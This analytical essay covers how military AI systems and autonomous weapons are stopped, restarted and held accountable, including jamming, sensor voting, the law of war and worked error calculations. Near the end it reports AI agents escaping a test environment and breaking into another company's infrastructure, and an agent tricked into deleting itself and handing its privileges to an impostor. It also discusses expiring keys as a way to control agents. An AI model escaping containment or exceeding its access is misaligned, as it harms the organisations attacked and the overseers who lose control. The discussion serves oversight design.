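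In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, Stanovych (2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare cannot shoot down or redirect these drones. This is one adviser's account, and it does not establish how the drones' software reacts to jamming. But if he is right, jamming protects the intended targets and leaves live warheads over a city. Only the drones' makers, not the defenders, can choose the safe state, and the makers had little reason to protect people in Kyiv.

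### Defences and their costs

*Authenticated commands* stop an enemy from forging orders, because the weapon accepts only messages that carry a secret code. But simple codes can fail in unexpected ways. In a textbook example in Anderson's chapter, an enemy without the key has a one in 337 chance of forging an order, but after intercepting a genuine order can change it into the opposite one every time. Using a fresh key for each message and protecting the message's exact content prevents this. The right people must also have the right keys at the right time, or the weapon will reject a genuine stop. American weapons laboratories found that soldiers could not use passwords of more than twelve digits in battle. Authentication does not prevent jamming, because an enemy can block a message without being able to read or forge it.

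Requiring two people to approve a stop makes deception harder but slows the stop down. It may also add less protection than it seems to. In 2007 American airmen mistakenly loaded six live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. Several people should have caught the error but none did, and Anderson cites this as an example of people taking less care because they rely on others.

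*Independent sensors* make false readings harder to create. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russian drones can compare the ground with stored images, which gives them a second way to find their position. Some Ukrainian drones do the same. More sensors add cost and weight, and designers must decide what happens when they disagree:

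| Rule | Sensors an enemy must fool to cause a false stop | Sensors an enemy must fool to prevent a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, either can trigger a stop | One | Two |
| Two sensors, both must agree on a stop | Two | One |
| Three sensors, the majority decides | Two | Two |

With two sensors, designers can guard against an enemy causing a stop or preventing one, but not both. A third sensor protects against both if no single trick can fool two sensors at once.

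Better antennas also make jamming harder, but they don't prevent it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers for each upgraded Shahed.

*Varied monitors* limit how many weapons one trick can stop. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of finding a trick that works against any given monitor. If 200 drones share one monitor, the chance of losing them all is 10%. If the fleet instead uses four different monitors on 50 drones each, and a trick against one does not work on the others, that chance falls to one in 10,000. The average loss is still 20 drones, however, and the chance of losing at least 50 rises to about 34%. Variety is therefore worthwhile when losing every drone at once would be a disaster, but the army has to test and maintain four monitors instead of one.

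*Delayed stops* force an enemy to keep up a trick for longer, but they also make genuine stops take just as much longer. That may be acceptable for a surveillance drone but not for a launcher that fires every two seconds. *Partial stops* reduce what the enemy gains if the trick works. For example, a drone that loses its link might hold fire but keep watching the road. But if the drone resumes its attack when the signal returns, the enemy may try to imitate that signal.

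The choice of safe state also affects how much an enemy gains from jamming. If a jammed munition lands intact, the enemy may capture it and study its software. If it destroys itself over empty ground, the enemy learns less but has still eliminated it. If it withdraws beyond the jamming and waits, it can attack later, so the enemy gains only a delay. But it stays armed and in the air while it waits, and it will come down if it runs out of fuel before the link returns.

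## Who answers for a stop, or for a failure to stop?

People can die because a weapon stopped or because it failed to stop. The law of war requires attackers to call off certain attacks but does not specify who must do so, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine may. Hardly anyone thinks a machine can be held responsible. When an automatic disengagement trigger errs, therefore, either nobody is responsible or responsibility falls on the people who designed, approved or used it.

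### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

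The clause before the one on cancelling an attack places other duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including the duty to verify targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what that duty requires when a weapon selects the targets. The clause on cancelling doesn't specify who must cancel or to whom the problem must become apparent. These gaps don't matter for a soldier with a rifle, who sees the target, judges it and stops firing. They can matter once a loitering munition has lost its link, because its sensors may then provide the only view of the target.

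The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a person should remain able to cancel an attack. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that attackers have a continuing duty to do everything feasible to call off an unlawful attack, so neither advance instructions nor a self-deactivation mechanism can be enough on its own. It wants designers to let the user monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. If another weapon would allow someone to intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians, the commander may have to use that one instead.

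This reading does not exclude automatic triggers. If the user cannot intervene, the ICRC wants the weapon to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. However, Article 57(2)(b) requires that an unlawful attack be called off, and neither this fallback nor the self-destruction clause in the UN draft can do that if the attack comes before the mechanism acts.

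Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that a machine may carry out the duty. Jensen reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without requiring that a human perform it, and suggests that machines may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. Jensen holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, but that the evidence for doing so can come from outside or from the weapon itself. Jensen also quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as merely a product of its history. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes a related position, that the law regulates how people use weapons and how much care commanders take, not the technology as such.

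The wording gives Jensen some support, since the drafters named people in one clause and not in the next. But they may have wanted the duty to cover everyone involved, including a pilot who first notices a mistake. Everyone involved in 1977 was human, so the omission is weak evidence that a machine may carry out the duty. However, the law has never banned all weapons that cannot be recalled, and Jensen points out that a missile or an artillery shell cannot be recalled once fired.

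A machine could also meet the duty without making any legal judgement. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is very hard for a munition, because the advantage depends on the rest of the battle. Breaking off whenever it detects a person within 50 metres is much easier. Article 57(2)(b) does not forbid cancelling a lawful attack, so a rule stricter than the law would satisfy the clause as long as the sensors worked. Such a rule would cause more false stops, and an enemy who learned it could keep a civilian beside every target, although the protocol forbids using civilians as shields.

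### The American position

The United States is not a party to the protocol. According to the Lieber Institute's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest*, Türkiye is the only other NATO member outside it. American forces and most of their allies therefore have different treaty obligations when they fight together.

The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions when planning and conducting attacks. Its 2019 paper for the UN talks, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, says that this duty falls on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines. The command as a whole fulfils the duty, so one officer may decide whether a precaution is feasible while another carries it out. The paper lists both monitoring and self-deactivation mechanisms as useful precautions.

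An earlier paper, the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), stated that nobody has to program the machine itself to make law-of-war assessments. Together, the two papers imply that a person owes the duty but can meet at least part of it with a device fitted before launch.

### The argument for a human-only trigger

Someone could go further than the ICRC and reserve the stop for people altogether:

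1. Stopping a weapon can cost lives.
2. Someone must be answerable for any choice that can cost lives.
3. A machine cannot be answerable.
4. Therefore a person must choose whether to stop.

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) quotes a well-known line from an IBM training manual, which uses similar reasoning to conclude that "a computer must never make a management decision".

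The first premise is true of a warship's missile defences but hardly of a surveillance drone that flies home when it loses its link, so the argument covers only some stops at best. The third premise is the least controversial. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats it as undisputed, and the UN negotiating text places legal obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". Michael McQuade of the Defense Innovation Board made the same point to Breaking Defense: "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh well.'"

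The conclusion follows only if the person who answers must also be the one who decides at the time, and none of the premises establishes that. The second premise requires only that someone be answerable, and that could be the person who set the limit. For example, rocket safety staff choose the boundaries before a launch, and an inquiry can question them about those boundaries afterwards.

A person who sets a limit in advance is answerable for it only if an inquiry can identify them, they had the authority to choose differently, and they could have foreseen the kind of situation that arose. An official who approves a monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 flying hours has accepted that some alarms will come at a bad moment, and can explain why that seemed worthwhile. An engineer who left a default value in a settings file that no commander ever saw did not really make that choice.

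For a person to answer for a limit on a weapon, the weapon must also still work as it did when they approved it. ICRC (2026) warns that machine learning can change how a weapon functions after activation and leave its user unable to understand, predict or explain what it does.

The ICRC's view that advance instructions are not enough does not clearly support a human-only trigger. The ICRC is concerned that an attack will continue when it should not. A human-only trigger makes that more likely, because if jamming cuts the link, the only person allowed to stop the attack cannot do so.

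### Is ending force different from starting it?

The United States said in 2018 that its policy deliberately permits weapons that make programmed "decisions" about targets. Anyone who accepts that a machine may start an attack can hardly object that it is too unaccountable to end one. Opponents of autonomous weapons can consistently object to both, but they too have a reason to treat ending an attack differently from starting one.

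A machine that wrongly attacks a truck kills people, and nobody can undo that. If it wrongly breaks off an attack on a military truck, the army can usually try again. This is a good reason to demand more human involvement in starting an attack than in ending one.

The difference shrinks when the weapon is protecting people. Suppose a monitor wrongly shuts down a warship's defences and an incoming missile kills 20 sailors. The crew sailed within range because they had those defences, and removing protection that people rely on is much closer to harming them than never offering it would be. So although the enemy fired the missile, the shutdown is more than a failure to save the sailors, which many people consider less serious than killing.

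The same is true of civilians in a city that relies on an air-defence battery. Article 58 of *Additional Protocol I* requires parties to a conflict to protect civilians under their control against the dangers of military operations, to the maximum extent feasible. Fielding a battery that shuts down too easily could arguably breach that duty.

So stopping force is usually less serious than using it in an attack, but often not in defence. That does not justify letting only a human shut down the warship's system, because an operator would often be too slow to prevent a wrong shot. But whoever sets the limits on a defensive system should justify the rule for shutting it down as carefully as the rule for firing.

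### The moral crumple zone

A human trigger can also be merely nominal. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the moral and legal blame when the whole system malfunctions.

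For example, the operator of the launcher that fires at a truck every two seconds needs 13 seconds to stop it, so it makes seven wrong attacks. The operator could not have prevented the second shot, yet an investigator could truthfully write that the operator had a stop button and did not press it until seven trucks had been hit. The decisions that mattered were to let the launcher fire so quickly and to rely on one person to stop it.

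Soldiers may be especially exposed to this kind of blame. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said that people trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed or hurried, as soldiers usually are. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, argue that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have human control in any substantive sense. Likewise, a stop button gives no substantive control if nobody has the time or information to use it.

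*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says that a person's responsibilities may depend on their role and authority, and that others must judge a decision on the information available at the time. By that standard, the launcher's operator did nothing wrong. This suggests that the law already protects such an operator, but Elish's concept covers moral blame as well as legal blame, and an operator can lose a career and a reputation without going to court.

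Another reply is that the operator is only one of many people responsible. Jensen uses an example from Merel Ekelhof, in which bad weather prevents a fighter pilot from seeing the target. The pilot has to trust the staff who checked it, including a lawyer, and the aircraft's computer. Jensen concludes that responsibility also extends to commanders and to those who develop, review and approve weapons, which leaves no accountability gap. (Jensen's list of those responsible for executing an attack even includes the autonomous weapon itself, which is hard to square with the UN text.)

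Spreading responsibility protects the operator from taking all the blame, but it does not ensure that anyone will be held accountable. If ten people each made a small, reasonable decision, an inquiry may find none of them at fault. SIPRI observed that the policy debate had paid little attention to how people would be held responsible in practice.

An operator with a useless stop button may get too much of the blame, but removing the operator could make it harder to hold anyone responsible when the commander has no link to the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming has cut a drone's link, only what people did before launch matters for liability. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the drone then unforeseeably kills someone.

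Operators can also use the argument that they are unfairly blamed for a system's failures as an excuse. An operator who had six hours to reject a mistaken building strike cannot blame the speed of the machine. Armies could run drills to tell whether the fault lies with the design or the operator. If 38 of 40 trained operators fail to stop a simulated launcher in time, the design is at fault, but if 38 succeed, an operator who failed should have to explain why.

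### One false stop and one missed stop

The false stop happens on the warship. The monitor shuts down all the defences because of one unclassified object, and ten seconds later a missile kills 20 sailors.

As an example of a missed stop, suppose a munition is sent to circle over a road for an hour and look for military trucks. Jamming cuts its link after 40 minutes. Five minutes later, it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, its monitor raises no alarm, and the munition kills four people.

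| Who might answer | Question after the false stop | Question after the missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Was there time to switch the defences back on? | Did anything look wrong before the link failed? |
| Commander | Was the monitor still using its peacetime limits? | Why send the munition over a road that civilians use? |
| Official who approved the limits | Why could one unclassified object shut down everything? | Why could the munition attack without a link? |
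| Tester | Did any test combine an unclassified object with a mass attack? | How many civilian trucks did the monitor miss in tests? |
| Manufacturer | Did the company know of false alarms and keep quiet? | Did the company train the software on too few civilian trucks? |

The operator has the least to answer for in both cases. The warship's operator probably had too little time to reverse the shutdown. The official who approved a total shutdown as the safe state has the most to explain. Article 57(2)(b) does not apply to these deaths, because it protects civilians from attacks and the sailors died when their own defences failed. The inquiry would therefore mostly fall under military discipline and national law.

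The missed stop could violate the law of war, but it does not do so automatically. The United States maintains that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction does not violate the law "as such", but also that using a machine does not excuse anyone from legal responsibility. An inquiry that applied these positions would focus on what the commander knew at launch about civilian traffic, jamming and the monitor's record.

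The ICRC takes a stricter view and considers an attack indiscriminate if someone activates a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By that standard, if the commander could have expected such mistakes on this road, the launch itself was unlawful, and stopping the weapon would only have prevented the consequences.

Testers can defend themselves well if they reported the monitor's weaknesses accurately, since the question of responsibility then passes to whoever accepted the risk. Amoroso describes the autonomy of these weapons as a new kind of challenge for legal reviews of new weapons, because the lawyers have to assess what the weapon can actually do as well as whether it is lawful in itself. The ICRC says a state must carry out a new review if learning software changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

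The manufacturer's responsibility is the least settled. The United States counts designers and developers among those responsible for their own decisions, but only those decisions "governed by IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). This limit may exclude the choice of training images. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the UN group's 2026 report for assigning no responsibility to technology companies, and wants them to be liable.

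Criminal cases would often fail, so administrative accountability, a less drastic process, may achieve more. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson's argument for this approach, which consists of inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the armed forces or the wider government. An inquiry does not have to prove criminal intent. It can also examine a false stop that broke no law, and lead to a change in the limit before the same thing happens on another ship.

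### What an inquiry would need to know

None of this works without records. The United States suggested in 2019 that weapons could automatically log their own operation, and could flag unusual uses for review, much as banks flag suspicious payments. For a stop, useful records would include:

- the limits in force, who approved them, when and why
- the software version and its test results
- the monitor's readings, including those that did not trigger a stop
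- what the operator's screen showed, and every command the operator sent
- when the link was working, and when the weapon received and carried out each command
- who restarted the system, and on what information

Readings that did not trigger a stop are worth logging because a missed stop leaves no event to record. Suppose the munition's monitor stops an attack when its score reaches 0.80. If the civilian truck scored 0.79, the monitor detected something and the limit was arguably too high, which is a question for the official who approved it. If the truck scored 0.10, the monitor detected almost nothing, and the testers and the manufacturer have more to explain. Logging one 100-byte entry a second takes only about 360 kilobytes an hour, although storing the video as well would take far more.

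The clocks also have to agree. If the clock on the operator's console is five seconds fast, an operator who responded at once may appear to have hesitated. Accurate times are an operator's best protection against taking the blame for a system's failure, because the operator can use them to prove that the warning came too late.

A munition usually destroys its own log when it explodes. It could transmit the log in flight, but jamming would block the signal, and transmitting might reveal the munition's position. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that on jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. Investigators would then have only the records from before the link failed, so the written reasons for the limits would be especially important.

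False stops may escape investigation for a different reason. The United States lists procedures for reporting and reviewing possible violations of the law among the practices that promote accountability. Needlessly breaking off an attack violates no law, so a munition's crew might never have to report it under such procedures. Unless armies require separate reports of false stops, they will not find out how often their automatic triggers err in combat.

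## How can human and automatic triggers be combined?

A military AI system can have both a human trigger and an automatic one, but its designers then have to decide what happens when only one of them is activated. If a warship's automatic monitor signals a shutdown and the operator wants the defences on, the outcome depends on whether the designers let either trigger stop the system or required both. Designers can also let the automatic trigger act first and give a person the final decision. Each arrangement needs a rule about who may restart the system.

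### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement lets either the person or the machine stop the system independently. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed controls of this kind for an armed robot. Software checks each attack against the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks any attack that would break them. The operator can also immediately withdraw the robot's permission to fire, without going through any explanation first. Only a person should be able to restart the system, and restarting it should be harder than stopping it, because neither the operator nor the software could reliably stop the system if each could freely cancel the other's stops.

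If *both must agree*, the system keeps running until the operator and the monitor have both signalled a stop. This prevents a single false alarm from shutting down a system that people depend on, such as missile defences. But if jamming cuts the link, the operator's signal can't reach the weapon, and the monitor can't stop it alone. Here too, a person should decide whether to restart the system, and should require a repair first, because a stop signalled by both is rarely a false alarm.

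An automatic monitor can also announce a stop and carry it out unless a person objects in time. Railways treated silence in a similar way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an 1898 rule book under which a train driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. If there is no time to object, the monitor effectively decides alone, but if there is plenty of time and the person objects whenever they see nothing wrong, the system stops only when both agree. Whoever is allowed to object should also have the authority to restart the system, because restarting it is much like objecting late.

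Alternatively, the machine can *suspend* the system and leave restart authority with a person, who can investigate while the system does no further harm and then decide whether to resume or deactivate it. Perez thinks this is sometimes the safest design. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes something close to it. The software blocks a forbidden attack, notifies the robot's planning software so that it can replan, and advises the operator. But the robot apparently doesn't have to wait for the operator's answer, so this is not a full suspension.

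Developers of autonomous systems seem to prefer involving a person when violations or errors occur. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports that their most common responses were notifying the operator (30%) and handing over control (20%). Only 3% mentioned taking control away from the operator. The survey had 34 respondents on this topic.

Finally, operation can *lapse unless a person renews it*. Naval gunfire offers a precedent with a human crew. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Supporting Arms Observer Spotter and Controller* explains that a spotter can put a ship's guns "at my command", which means that while the spotter is correcting the aim, the ship must report that it is ready and wait for the order to fire each salvo. If the radio fails, the ship does not fire. Renewing permission is a form of restarting, so whoever can renew it holds restart authority. The danger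 is that operators will renew permission out of habit. If a weapon needs renewal every two minutes, its operator receives 30 requests an hour and, after agreeing to 29, may not look closely at the thirtieth.

### How combining triggers changes the errors

Suppose an operator misses 30% of faults and wrongly stops 1% of missions in which the system is working as intended, while a monitor misses 5% of faults and wrongly stops 5% of such missions. If their errors are independent, the combined rates can be calculated by multiplication.

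If either the human or the automatic trigger can stop the system, a fault gets through only when both miss it, which happens for 1.5% of faults (30% of 5%). About 6% of sound missions are stopped by mistake, because a mission continues only when neither trigger stops it (99% of 95%, or about 94%). If both must agree to stop the system, they catch only the faults that both notice (70% of 95%, or 66.5%) and miss the other 33.5%. They stop a sound mission only when both are wrong about it, which happens in 0.05% of sound missions, or one in 2,000.

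Now suppose that the operator and the monitor rely on the same camera, and that it blinds both in 10% of faults. The original rates apply to the other 90%:

| Who can stop the mission | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, shared camera | Sound missions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 30% | 37% | 1% |
| Monitor alone | 5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Either | 1.5% | About 11% | About 6% |
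| Only both together | 33.5% | About 40% | 0.05% |

Adding the operator to the monitor removes 70% of the monitor's missed stops if their errors are independent, but only about 22% if they share a camera. A more attentive operator would hardly help when the camera is shared, because even a perfect one would miss the 10% of faults that the camera hides. Giving the operator a different view of the target would help more.

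*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the same multiplication to laboratory safety. A researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70% would together miss 6%. Radpour warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous, as when people defer to a mistaken AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also identifies this deference, known as automation bias, as a problem for human oversight. If an operator trusts a silent monitor and therefore misses 60% of the faults it missed, the pair miss 3% of all faults instead of 1.5%.

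Correlation can also undermine the main advantage of requiring agreement, which is fewer false stops. If every sound mission that alarms the operator also triggers the monitor, the false-stop rate rises from 0.05% to 1%.

Letting the monitor stop the mission unless the operator objects falls somewhere in between. If the operator has time to consider half of the monitor's alarms, and objects whenever they see no fault, the pair miss about 19% of faults and falsely stop about 2.5% of sound missions.

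### When is a stop worth its cost?

Radpour treats false alarms as an inconvenience and missed hazards as potential catastrophes. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but on a warship under attack the costs may be the other way round. A simple rule takes both costs into account. Let *p* be the probability that there is a fault, given everything known at the time. C_stop is the cost of a false stop and C_harm the cost of a missed one. Stopping costs (1 − *p*) × C_stop on average, and continuing costs *p* × C_harm. Stopping is therefore better when

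*p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm)

If a missed stop is nine times as harmful as a false stop, a stop is justified once there is a 10% chance that it is needed. The threshold rises to 90% if the reverse is true.

The rule also helps to choose between arrangements. Suppose 5% of missions have a fault and the errors are independent. In 10,000 missions, the monitor alone will call for a stop in about 143 of the 500 faulty missions and about 470 of the 9,500 sound ones. When only the monitor objects, the probability of a fault is therefore about 23%. The other combinations work out like this:

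| Who calls for a stop | Probability of a fault | Stop if the threshold is 10%? | Stop if the threshold is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor only | 23% | Yes | No |
| Operator only | 16% | Yes | No |
| Neither | Less than 0.1% | No | No |

With these numbers, either the human or the automatic trigger should be able to stop the mission alone if a missed stop is nine times as bad as a false one. If a false stop is nine times as bad as a missed one, the mission should stop only when both triggers agree.

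If only 1% of missions have a fault, the result changes, and it would be better to require the monitor and the operator to agree before stopping the mission. The probability of a fault is about 5.5% when only the monitor calls for a stop and about 3.6% when only the operator does. Both are below the 10% needed to justify stopping when a missed stop is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary one. A missed stop would have to be about 27 times as harmful to justify letting either one stop the mission alone.

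These averages can understate how much a particular operator knows. The 16% covers both an operator with a vague suspicion and one who has just heard on the radio that a ceasefire has begun. The second operator is almost certainly right and should not need the monitor's agreement. The rule also requires someone to put numbers on deaths and lost missions, and people will dispute those numbers. It applies only where there is doubt, because once it is apparent that a target is civilian, the law requires the attack to end, whatever the rule's threshold.

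### Should only a person be able to restart a system?

A common proposal is to let a machine stop a system but allow only a person to restart it. Naval gun crews follow a similar rule among themselves. According to FAS's *Gunnery Officer*, a summary of US Navy gun orders, anyone who sees a dangerous condition can order "Silence", and everyone freezes. Only the on-site supervisor can order "Carry On", once the problem is fixed.

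*Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, from the manual for a fire-support simulator, describes another naval rule, under which anyone can order a ship to check (stop) firing, but the same person must cancel the order before the mission continues. This makes sense between people, since whoever saw the danger should know whether it has passed. It would work badly with an automatic monitor, because a monitor that stopped a weapon by mistake would also control when it restarts.

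Arkin and colleagues made their robot much harder to restart than to stop. One operator can stop it from firing, but overriding the software's refusal to fire takes codes from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system then notifies higher authorities. The researchers thought it might be wiser to leave this override out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That claim is too strong, because the software could still approve an attack on a civilian truck and the operator could fail to notice.

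Requiring a person to restart a suspended system prevents a faulty weapon from repeatedly switching itself back on, and it identifies someone who can answer for the decision. But a person may be too slow to restart a warship's defences, or unable to reach a drone that has lost its link. People also make mistakes about when to restart. In the worked example, the monitor catches 95 of every 100 faults. If it suspends those missions, and the operator still misses 30% of faults and releases every mission that looks sound, about 28 faulty systems go back into action.

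The person who restarts a stopped system needs evidence that the problem is gone. Aviation regulators demanded such evidence after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, when it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed "before further flight". Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that none gives a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. Military texts, which don't specify who has the authority to restart a system, are therefore typical.

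Requiring a person to restart the system makes most sense when the stop suggests a fault in the system itself, and less sense when the cause was external and easy to measure and has gone away. If a drone pauses because a ridge has blocked its link, it could resume when it receives an authenticated signal, within limits that a person set before launch. If it pauses because its software may have mistaken a civilian truck for a military one, a person should decide whether it resumes.

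### What a stop leaves behind

The choice of arrangement also depends on the safe state, which has to last until somebody takes charge of the system. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) calls it vital that people can override or shut down a robot without causing inadvertent harm. A 2013 railway accident in Quebec shows how a shutdown can cause harm. An engineer had parked a train of crude oil on a slope with too few hand brakes, relying partly on air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions, and this cut off the air supply. According to Perez, the brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people.

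### A loitering munition

A loitering munition's safe state is to break off its attack and circle over empty ground, and to come down there disarmed if its fuel runs low. If the target is a military truck that will probably still be there in ten minutes, stopping the attack by mistake does far less harm than killing civilians. The operator and the munition should therefore each be able to stop the attack, but only the operator should be able to resume it.

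The American Switchblade 600 has a human trigger. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) describes a "wave-off" feature that lets operators abort an attack if non-combatants are near the target, then order the missile to attack the same target or another one. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* adds that a person must take part in arming it. The manufacturer advertised that operators could abort "at any time", but this requires a working radio link and, in earlier versions, was reportedly impossible once the final dive began. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* advertises a newer version that operators can control despite jamming, with added on-board software that can recognise targets.

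This arguably makes the munition too easy for an enemy to stop. If jamming triggers an automatic stop and then prevents the operator from resuming the attack, the munition is lost rather than delayed by ten minutes. People may even die if the target is a radar guiding missiles towards a crewed aircraft. For such a mission, the commander should be able to set a higher threshold for automatic stops before launch, and the operator should still be able to abort.

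### Close-in ship defence under attack

A warship's safe state under missile attack is to keep shooting at clear threats and hold fire only on the object in doubt. Gun crews already separate firing from other tasks. FAS notes that they keep tracking targets under both "Cease Fire" and "Check Fire".

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that is an American warship's last defence against missiles, also ends individual engagements automatically. It assesses whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire, according to a Navy description on GulfLINK, a Pentagon website. People still control when it can fire. FAS's *WEAPON POSTURE 1* leaves automatic engagement to the command's discretion, and operators must change the system's mode before any weapon can fire.

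Both kinds of error have happened with the Phalanx. Military Machine, a website for military enthusiasts, reports that the gun was working when missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, but the crew had not engaged it. It adds that the Navy then required automatic mode in combat zones. National Security Journal reports that a Phalanx once fired on a friendly American jet.

During an attack, a false shutdown of the whole system is likely to do more harm than a missed one, so shutting down the whole system should require triggers from both the operator and the monitor. Refineries have a comparable rule, because an abrupt shutdown can cause an accident. Perez reports that in California any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown, but only a qualified operator may order one. After a shutdown, the operator should be able to restart the defences with a single action.

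A gun can destroy a friendly aircraft long before two parties agree to switch it off. Letting either party hold fire on a single object reduces this risk, but it could also let an incoming missile through. If a monitor wrongly holds fire on 5% of incoming missiles, independently each time, and ten arrive, there is about a 40% chance that it holds fire on at least one. Under attack, the monitor should therefore need positive evidence that an object is friendly before holding fire. Its hold should also expire within a second or two unless that evidence persists, so in this case the machine should be able to resume firing without a person.

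### A group of drones

When one drone in a group behaves oddly, it should hold fire, move to an agreed height and circle away from the others while they continue. Stopping it in place could cause a collision. Modern trains avoid a similar problem. Perez explains that if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform.

The best arrangement is for the machine to suspend a suspect drone and a person to decide whether it rejoins the group. In a group of 200 drones that are all working properly, the monitor from the worked example would needlessly suspend about ten per mission. If the operator needs 30 seconds to review each one, the reviews take about five minutes in total.

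This may fail when many drones suspend themselves at once. A bad software update could make all 200 do so, and reviewing them one by one would take 100 minutes. Some would run out of fuel before they were reviewed, and a hurried operator would be tempted to release them all together. One remedy would be to require a second person's approval for a mass restart, as Arkin's team did for overriding a refusal to fire. That would slow down a legitimate restart, but a fault that affects every drone is a reason to restart them carefully.

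### A cyber-defence agent

A cyber-defence agent is software that looks for intruders in a network and acts against them, for example by blocking accounts or disconnecting computers. In its safe state, it makes no new changes, cancels the instructions it has scheduled and leaves proven fixed defences running. Ending the program might not achieve this. Perez points out that stopping an agent at one site can leave its activity running elsewhere.

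The agent's permission can be set to lapse unless a person renews it, so nobody has to find every copy to stop it. The agent needs passwords or digital keys to change anything, so if those keys expire every hour, all its copies lose access together. The keys must come from a system that the agent cannot alter. Perez makes the related point that an AI model can only request an action. Ordinary software carries out the request, so withdrawing that software's access stops the action, whatever the model requests next.

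Controlling access can work even when nobody knows where an agent came from. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Perez, Hugging Face halted the attack while its origin was still unknown, and OpenAI took four more days to recognise the agents as its own.

However, an attacker who knows the schedule could keep the responsible officer busy until the agent's access lapses, and then strike. The fixed defences would still be running but might not be enough. An officer also cannot review thousands of changes before each renewal, so the approval may become a formality. Allowing several officers to renew access would help with the first problem, and showing them a short list of the most consequential changes would help with the second. Their orders also need authentication. Perez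 describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only copied its owner's display name.

### A targeting aid

Software that recommends targets does no harm until someone acts on a recommendation. In its safe state, it issues no new recommendations and marks those it has already sent as suspect, while analysts go back to working without it. Only turning the program off would leave its earlier mistakes on a commander's list.

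Strikes planned hours ahead leave time for a person to object. When the monitor finds something wrong, it could announce that it will withdraw the recommendations in 30 minutes unless a named officer objects. No strikes based on them would take place in the meantime. If nobody is paying attention, the recommendations disappear, which is a less harmful mistake than leaving faulty ones in place. Commanders can still reject any recommendation, and the named officer would decide when to restart the software.

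It can be difficult to know whether an objection is justified. The Defense Innovation Board warned that software for predictive analysis may have no "ground truth", meaning no known correct answers to check its output against. The officer and the monitor may also rely on the same faulty intelligence, like an operator and a monitor that share a camera. An officer under pressure to supply targets could then object every time, and the software would never stop.

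The officer should therefore have to check a random sample against an independent source before objecting. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong and the source reveals every error, the officer has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 20. If no independent source exists, the officer has no good basis for an objection, and the recommendations should lapse.
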